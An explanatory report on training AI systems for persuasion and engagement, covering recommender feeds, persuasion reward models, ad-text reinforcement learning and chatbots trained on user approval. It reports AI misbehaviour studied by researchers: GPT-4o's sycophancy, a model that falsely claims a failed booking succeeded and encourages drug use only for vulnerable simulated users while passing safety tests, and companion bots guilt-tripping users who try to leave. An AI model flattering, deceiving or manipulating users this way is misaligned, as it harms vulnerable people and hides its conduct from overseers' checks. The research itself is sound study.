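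The change in opinion was modest. About 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may react differently from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also don't show whether X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because they were engaging or for some other reason.

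The two extension experiments show that a ranking designed to change an attitude can shift it a little. The plausible range for the effect of reducing hostile posts was 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. Stray and colleagues' rankings also slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms. Their most surprising result may be that people spent more time on X, because it means X's own ranking was not maximising the time its desktop users spent there.

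### Fitting the user or changing the user

A recommender system can raise engagement by finding things a user already likes. It could also do so by changing what the user likes, so that they become easier to satisfy. Engagement records alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

Suppose a woman clicks on 60% of the cooking videos she is offered and 30% of the angry political ones, but each political video she is offered makes her 10 percentage points more likely to click on the next political one, up to a limit of 90%. If the system offers her one video a day for ten days, she will click on six on average if they are all about cooking. If they are all political, she will click on 6.9, because her chance of clicking rises from 30% to 90% and stays there. A system trained only to get the next click will choose cooking, but one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over the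 ten days will choose politics, changing her behaviour without being told to.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes a way to catch this before a system goes live. A developer first uses records of past behaviour to train a model of how recommendations change users' preferences. The developer then runs the new recommender on simulated users and compares their preferences with a standard for "safe" change. The standard might be the preferences people started with, or those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. During training, the recommender loses reward for moving people too far from the standard. For example, the ten political videos were worth only three clicks when judged by the woman's original tastes.

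In the researchers' simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty stayed significantly closer to safe shifts than those trained without it. Ranking the recommenders using the estimated preference model also gave the same order as ranking them using the simulation's true preferences. With real people, researchers can observe only behaviour, so they can't check the estimates against true preferences. Someone must also decide which changes are safe, and a strict standard would penalise a system for introducing a pop fan to jazz.

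There is good evidence that deployed recommender systems change their users, but little evidence that they do so to make users easier to satisfy. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm changed whom people followed and some of what they believed, but not that it favoured those changes because they would bring more engagement later. Milli and colleagues point out that studies of YouTube found viewers often reached extreme videos through outside links and their own subscriptions, although many people had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step.

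Companies that optimise for the long term, as YouTube says it does, have the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe, and a company that trained a chatbot on engagement would have it too. To find out whether this incentive affects how a deployed system behaves, researchers would need to compare the system with a version trained only on immediate responses and track users' tastes under both, which outsiders can't do with a browser extension.

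### How much of a precedent is this?

Engagement ranking is good evidence that developers can optimise influence over behaviour without defining good content. YouTube's engineers could make people watch for longer without a theory of what makes a video worth watching. Every visit gave them a new measurement to train on at almost no cost.

The evidence that recommender systems can control beliefs is much weaker, but the platforms weren't training them to do that. Even the researchers who wanted to reduce hostility chose their rankings from theory and did not retrain them on people's survey answers. Their small effects therefore don't show how much a feed trained directly on attitudes could change them. Such a feed would have much less data to learn from than one trained on engagement. Stray and colleagues collected about 26,000 responses in three rounds of surveys, while their extension recorded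 84 million likes, shares and other actions.

The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a field experiment in which US Twitter users became more polarised after seeing posts from opinion leaders on the other side. A system that maximised exposure to an argument could therefore strengthen opposition to it.

Recommender systems can also show only what people have already posted, so if nobody has written the argument that would change a particular reader's mind, no ranking can find it. Over time, though, ranking affects what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. The YouTube creators who changed the length of their videos were responding in this way. Experiments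 that change the feeds of a few thousand users mostly miss this effect, because the control group sees posts from the same writers. A language model can write the new message itself, without a publisher first having to notice which old ones did well.

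## Has training language models on people's measured responses made them more persuasive?

Two large experiments have used feedback from real people to make a language model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used changes in political opinion and increased the persuasive effect of freely available models by about a third. Meta used clicks on Facebook advertisements and increased clicks by 6.7%.

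### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

The 76,977 responses in Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments came from 42,357 people, because some took part more than once. The first experiment produced 56,283 usable conversations on 707 political issues and recorded how far each person's opinion moved. The researchers cut each conversation into partial versions, ending after the first exchange, the second and so on. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how much the listener would have been persuaded by the end. To keep this reward model from memorising quirks of the training data, they also trained it to predict the listener's next message, any thumbs up, and the listener's ratings of the conversation.

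In the later experiments, the reward model chose replies during live chats. Each time a participant sent a message, a language model drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Researchers call this best-of-k selection, where k is the number of drafts.

The formula for choosing the best of ten advertisements also applies here, in a more general form:

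expected gain = c × r × T

T is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects. The value of c depends only on k, the number of drafts. If the scores follow a bell curve, c is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so a developer gains more from a better reward model or more varied drafts than from adding drafts.

The researchers tested the method on two of Meta's open Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 405 billion. On average, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. According to the preprint, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model.

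The reward model helped frontier models, the most capable commercial systems of the time, much less. It made no detectable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average gain of 0.63 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models' replies differ less from one another, so the reward model has less to choose from, which would mean a smaller T in the formula.

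The team also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. They picked 9,270 conversations in which people had moved further than their initial opinions and backgrounds would predict, and trained the Llama models to imitate them. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a single person's change of opinion is a very noisy measure, so many of the "successful" conversations may have been ordinary ones with an unusually persuadable listener. The reward model had the advantage of also learning from failures.

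### Size, instructions and personal data

The same experiments compared the reward model with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, Llama models | Same models without it | 2.32 |
| Reward model chooses replies, frontier models | Same models without it | 0.63 |
| Imitating successful conversations, Llama models | Same models without it | 0.26, possibly chance |
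| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | Trend across all models | 1.59 |
| Information about the listener | No such information | 0.43 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Telling the Llama models to use facts helped about as much as the reward model did, and the instruction took only a paragraph to write. The AI that beat expert humans in June 2026 was given the same instruction, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

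Giving the models personal information about the listener, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, made little difference. No method of using it added more than 1 point, even when the reward model used it too.

The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o. This gain was larger than the 3.19 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power, but it doesn't show what training on persuasion can achieve, because OpenAI's training methods are not public.

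Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between the set-ups. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the same rate, those claims would add about 0.35 points, a seventh of the 2.32-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as which claims the models made or how they presented them.

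### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), and it rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. Using the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the Llama models. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points without clearly improving persuasion.

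The instruction to use facts often reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising set-ups. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

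These figures don't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. In one test, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts, and may have been slightly less so (−0.73 points, within the range of chance). This test was fairly weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all the set-ups, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others making the same number of claims.

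*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, offers a possible explanation. A model that packs in more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If so, inaccuracy is a side effect of saying more, and a developer could check the claims and remove the false ones without losing much persuasive power. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), fabrication also increased when researchers used reinforcement learning against simulated listeners.

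### How Meta trained a model on clicks

Meta used a reward model to train the language model that wrote the text, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used theirs only to choose between replies. Meta's Text Generation tool helps businesses reword their advertisements. A bookshop, for example, can type in one version, look through the tool's suggestions and run up to five versions on Facebook. The tool's first models learned to imitate examples of good rewrites. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models further on click rates to produce AdLlama, as they describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

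The team needed examples in which only the wording varied. Facebook already had them, because many advertisers had tested several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The team built about 7 million pairs of texts from these records and marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner. Comparing texts within one advertisement matters because people click on ads for restaurants and estate agents at different rates whatever the wording. The pairs were not perfect experiments, because Facebook's software adjusted which version to show as results came in, so the two texts may have reached somewhat different people.

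The reward model gives each text a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners receive high probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

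In the next stage, the language model wrote new advertisements and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text and y is the model's version. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those of the model it started as. The weights β and α set the size of the two penalties. The first penalty works like the one that kept the Reddit summaries close to human examples. The team added the second because the model tended to write overly long texts.

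Even with both penalties, too much training could make the advertisements repetitive or irrelevant while the reward model's scores kept rising. The team therefore chose a version from before the decline, with the help of a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

For ten weeks from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a true gain of between about 1% and 13%.

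The test measured the combined effect of the tool and the advertisers' own choices. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked its suggestions. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from giving Facebook's software more versions to choose from, not only from better writing.

### Why a weak verifier was enough

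The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs of advertisements, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of the problem was noise in the recorded results. A text with the minimum of 2,000 views and a click rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so two equally good texts can easily end up 10 clicks apart. Some of the recorded winners won by luck, and even a perfect judge would have failed to pick them.

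A judge that is right 57% of the time can still be useful. If scores and click rates both follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. By the formula for best-of-k selection, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 texts would raise the expected click rate by 1.63 × 0.22, or 0.36 standard deviations. A perfect judge would raise it by 1.63, so the weak judge provides about a fifth of the possible improvement, and scoring another text takes very little computation. AdLlama learned by reinforcement learning rather than by choosing from 12 texts, but it also benefited because a small tendency towards better texts adds up over many attempts.

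Political professionals can barely tell which of two messages will work better. A model with similarly low accuracy was enough to improve a commercial product, which bears on the claim that persuasion is unusually easy to train.

Advertisers usually want sales, and Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for them. They used clicks because purchases are much rarer. If 3% of viewers click and 2% of those who click buy something, detecting a 6.7% rise in clicks would take about 113,000 views of each version, while detecting the same relative rise in purchases would take nearly 6 million.

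### Later deployments and a small replication

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has since trained a model to increase conversions, the outcomes an advertiser wants after a click, such as purchases. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, used reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicts the share of views leading to a click and then a conversion. In a live test, this share was 9.19% higher than with Baidu's older system. A model fine-tuned on good advertisements gained 5.25% over the same system, so reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning by a little under 4%.

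Baidu's model also earned rewards for accuracy, relevance, variety and following advertising rules. In simpler versions without these safeguards, adding a reward for conversions to those for length and format raised the predicted conversion rate from 0.13% to 0.45%. But it also lowered the score for accuracy, relevance and compliance from 0.88 to 0.66 and made the advertisements more alike. The complete system scored 0.94 on those qualities, with a predicted conversion rate of 0.20%. The safeguards thus cut the predicted rate by more than half, although some of the higher rate may have come from exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

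Honesty does not always reduce appeal so much. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactor*, describe another Baidu system, which has written descriptions for more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026. Part of its reward comes from a click predictor that Baidu updates daily from users' behaviour. Other models compare each draft with the advertiser's web page and identify unsupported claims, so that the system can rewrite them. This raised the share of faithful descriptions from 73% under Baidu's previous system to 87%, with no loss of predicted appeal. In a live A/B test, the system also increased advertising revenue.

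Meta has also tried relying less on a weak reward model. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged. The language model drafts five versions of a message, a reward model trained on past A/B tests ranks them, and the language model uses the ranking to write five more. Staff review the most promising versions before a new experiment compares them on real users.

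In the largest test, Meta sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. The best of the 40 AI versions had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best of the 10 human ones. In two smaller tests, the advantages were 46.7% and 36.2%. These comparisons favour the AI, since the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of 10 even if the two groups are equally good on average. Meta also didn't send any AI versions written without the reward model, so the tests can't show how much the reward model contributed.

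The reward model would have been a bad way to pick the final email. The email it ranked first came 43rd out of 50, and none of its top ten beat the best human version, but its top 30 included five of the six emails that did. A separate reward model scored the texts highest after one round of rewriting and lower after the second and third. A developer with a weak verifier can therefore get good results by using it to propose candidates and using real people's responses to choose among them, provided that those responses arrive quickly.

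The evidence on political opinions is less encouraging. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests for persuasive writing. They then fine-tuned it on a collection of arguments, and finally trained it to prefer the arguments that had moved readers further. Fine-tuning increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. The final stage, the only one to use readers' measured responses, added 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero.

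This looks like the opposite of what Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the experiment was much smaller and may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect. In it, texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones, whereas a single message by GPT-4o changed opinions in the larger study. The preference training also relied on comparisons between individual readers, which are very noisy. At most, the result shows that a small set of such comparisons may not be enough to make a model more persuasive.

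### What the two main cases leave open

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in belief but did not use reinforcement learning to update the models that wrote the replies. Their method could only pick the best of 12 or 20 drafts, so it couldn't produce an argument that the model would almost never write. They think their figures understate what a reward model can do, because theirs chose only between replies written under the same instruction. A reward model that could also choose between strategies, such as storytelling and citing evidence, would have more varied replies to choose from.

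Jiang and colleagues did update their model, AdLlama, but they rewarded predicted clicks, and people can click on an advertisement without changing their minds. They also trained it in a single round on old, human-written advertisements. AdLlama never learned from how its own advertisements performed, which would have let it discover styles no advertiser had tried.

To combine the strengths of the two studies, a developer would reward a model for changing real people's opinions, update it and repeat the process. Clicks are easy enough to collect for this, but conversations take too much of people's time. The 56,283 conversations behind the political reward model averaged nine minutes each, or about 8,400 hours in total. The developer would need new conversations whenever the model's style had changed too much for the reward model's predictions to remain reliable.

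It is also unclear how long the extra persuasion lasts. In the first political experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but that experiment took place before the reward model existed. The reward model learned from opinions people gave immediately after chatting, so it may favour replies whose effects fade quickly.

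## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on user approval?

Companies that run chatbots get millions of conversations a day from their users without having to pay people to take part. Some users also press a thumbs-up button, ask for a different answer or come back the next day. These actions don't show whether a reply changed anyone's mind, but a developer can use them to label each past reply as good or bad, then train a reward model on the labels.

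| What the developer records | A reply counts as good if | A way to earn the reward without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The user presses the button | Flattery, or hiding bad news |
| Conversation length | The user sends more messages | Holding back something interesting |
| Retry button | The user doesn't ask for another version | Telling users what they expected to hear |
| Return visits | The user comes back on a later day | Making the user emotionally dependent |

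Everything in the last column is a way of influencing the user, so a developer who only wants a popular product may unintentionally train a chatbot to influence people. This skill differs from winning a political argument, because a chatbot can often gain more approval by agreeing with someone than by changing their mind.

### Longer chats at Chai

An early large-scale test came from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a language model that is small by today's standards. They fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

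They then trained a reward model on records of users' chats. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. If someone left after ten replies, the first eight counted as engaging and the last two did not. This label is crude, since people also leave for reasons unrelated to the chat, but more data compensated for that. Each tenfold increase in the number of records added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

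The reward model then picked the best of four drafts for each reply. In a 30-day test on new users, the team compared versions of the chatbot that used one of three reward models with a version that used none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
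| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that kept people talking the longest was the least effective at bringing them back. The figures for returning users have errors of about 4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not differ. One explanation is that people sometimes kept typing because the bot had not yet given them what they wanted. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

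Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model based on four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether longer conversations benefited users.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Chai used its reward model only to choose between drafts, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to change the chatbot itself. Users of Meta's AI assistant can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

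In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

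The version with the larger weight also began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for longer conversations would have had the opposite effect. Training on approval doesn't always make a chatbot prolong conversations, because the result depends on how users use the particular signal.

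### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it praised everything they wrote. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

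The company published two explanations. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.) The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admitted that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

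OpenAI's training on the clicks is documented, but how much the clicks were to blame is the company's own early estimate. The clicks were probably not the only approval signal. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

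Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users in an A/B test liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. Their response was a weak check on the training, because the training also depended on what users liked.

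Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Flattery that reaches everyone is easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval could produce something harder to spot. They used language models to play the users and to give the feedback, and trained a small Llama model on the results over several rounds. It had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the situations they chose:

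- Some users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them.
- Some asked for help with a booking that failed because of a software error they couldn't see.
- Some were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it.
- Some asked political questions that revealed their own views.

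Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the drug use, claim that the booking had succeeded, leave out the risks of smoking and agree with extreme political opinions.

In a second experiment with the therapist, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to treat almost everyone else properly. Suppose two users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sensible advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 98 people, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training on approval favours it.

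The model could tell vulnerable users from the others because each simulated user came with a short description, which suggested that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The researchers found that other cues also worked. When they asked the model to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but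 the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers built the vulnerability into them. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any commercial chatbot has learned it. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a few real users probably reward bad advice, and in their simulation a few such users were enough to produce the manipulation.

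### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Evidence from real products is strongest for apps that offer AI friends and partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested chatbots on six popular apps by saying goodbye after four exchanges of small talk, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this.

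The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and they randomly varied its reply. People who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a plea that the chatbot needed them stayed for 42 seconds.

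Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, but enjoyment did not. The team read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward model trained on message counts would score all of these conversations as successes. In a later experiment, such tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A reward for long-term use might therefore discourage the crudest tactics.

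The study doesn't show how the apps came to behave this way. A company may have trained its chatbot on engagement or written the tactics into its instructions, or the chatbot may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. Chai, which had published its method of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five apps, so these results don't show a simple link between that method and the behavior.

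### What OpenAI has done since

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether users return each day, week or month.

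Return visits are a better measure than clicks, but people may come back either because they got help or because they are lonely. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This is a correlation, and the explanation may be that unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI has remained under commercial pressure to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In a later memo, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Mint's reprint of the Journal's article. The article also reports that such signals had earlier brought a large rise in daily use. By spring 2026, OpenAI was also selling advertisements in ChatGPT priced per click (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads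 just went cost-per-click*). The memo is evidence that OpenAI meant to train on user feedback again, but the growth target and the advertisements show only that it had a reason to want more engagement.

People easily confuse the two, as a complaint from March 2026 shows. ChatGPT had begun ending its answers with teasers such as "you'll never believe", much like the farewell that worked best in the companion experiment. Particle.news's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that users called the teasers engagement-driven. The users may have been right, but the release notes only announced fewer teasers.

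### How much does approval reward real help?

Users also approve of replies because they are good. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Han and colleagues found that helpful replies generally scored higher for hearts too. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, its March 2026 announcement of a new default model, OpenAI credits user feedback with helping to reduce needless refusals and disclaimers. Expert raters might have missed how annoying these were. A developer who ignored approval altogether would probably build a worse chatbot.

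The trouble comes from giving user approval a large weight in training. In Meta's test, the larger weight produced about three times the gain in hearts but four times the loss in helpfulness. Some of that loss may have occurred because the other goals had less influence on training, but a developer who wants more hearts still has to accept it.

In OpenAI's defence, it noticed its worst mistake within days and reversed it, and psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at recognising mental health problems. But the version OpenAI restored in April was also too sycophantic, by Altman's account, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT that year. These cases can't show how often the chatbot was the cause.

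The quick correction also depended on many people noticing the flattery and disliking it. If a chatbot manipulated only the 2% of users who responded well to it, the other 98% would have nothing to report, and the 2% might be its most satisfied customers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold.

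## Can simulated listeners replace real people in training?

The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on political opinions needed about 8,400 hours of conversation with real people. A language model playing the listener can reply in a couple of seconds and report its opinion after every message. It can also begin each attempt with no memory of the last one, which a person can't do. With a simulated listener, persuasion meets four of Wei's five conditions for easy training about as well as code does. The remaining condition, low noise, is doubtful because the simulated listener's score may not track what persuades people.

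### Persuading a rational listener

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You based their training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The persuader chooses what information to reveal. The listener knows what the persuader wants and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

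Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are sound and 70 are faulty. Buyers can't tell them apart, and will buy a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. If the dealer reveals nothing, each car has a 30% chance and nobody buys. If the dealer has every car tested and publishes accurate results, 30 cars sell. But the dealer can do better with a laxer test that passes all the sound cars and 30 of the faulty ones. A buyer who knows exactly how lax the test is will work out that

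P(sound | passed) = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

This is just enough, so the dealer sells 60 cars without telling a lie. The buyers' average belief hasn't risen, since 60 cars at 50% and 40 cars at 0% still average 30%. The dealer has only arranged the beliefs so that more buyers are confident enough to buy.

The training followed the theory only loosely. The researchers took claims from collections of human arguments, including the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters argued for each claim, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, told to be fully rational, rated its agreement with the claim from 1 to 7. Reinforcement learning rewarded the persuader for raising that rating. The table shows the average rise over three rounds of argument with the better known of the two training algorithms they tried.

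| Listener | Rise before training | Rise after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.86 |

After training, the small model performed close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which raised the first listener's rating by 0.44. It was still far behind DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which raised the rating by 1.27. Some of the improvement carried over to the two listeners not used in its training, so the small model had learned more than the quirks of one listener.

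The choice of listener mattered much more than the training did. Before training, the persuader moved Mistral over six times as far as Llama. Shifts that large also fit the theory badly, because a rational listener who expects one-sided arguments should not move towards the persuader on average. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are imperfect stand-ins for rational listeners.

Forty-five people also assessed the Llama listener in 149 transcripts. They thought its opinion had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. This is evidence that the simulation looks plausible. But the persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1 rather than the trained model, and nobody tried to persuade the participants.

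### Rewarding every turn

A yes or no at the end of a conversation gives little information about which remarks helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore rewarded the persuader after every turn. (A process reward is a reward for the steps taken, as opposed to the result.)

In one of their scenarios, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. The model playing him receives a profile hidden from the persuader. In it, he doubts the chief medical officer's good intentions and fears that changing the protocol would reopen an internal review of two complications. The persuader has to discover these concerns by talking to him. The head of critical care can accept, accept on one condition, refuse or leave the matter undecided.

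After each of the listener's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener in the copy. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The score for each question is the probability the model gives to "yes" minus the probability it gives to "no". If B is the average of the three scores, the reward for turn t is

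r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

For example, if B rises from −0.9 to −0.5 and then to 0.7, the rewards for the two turns are 0.2 and 0.6. The rewards always add up to half the total change, so the persuader gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. The software then deletes the copy so that the questions don't influence the real conversation.

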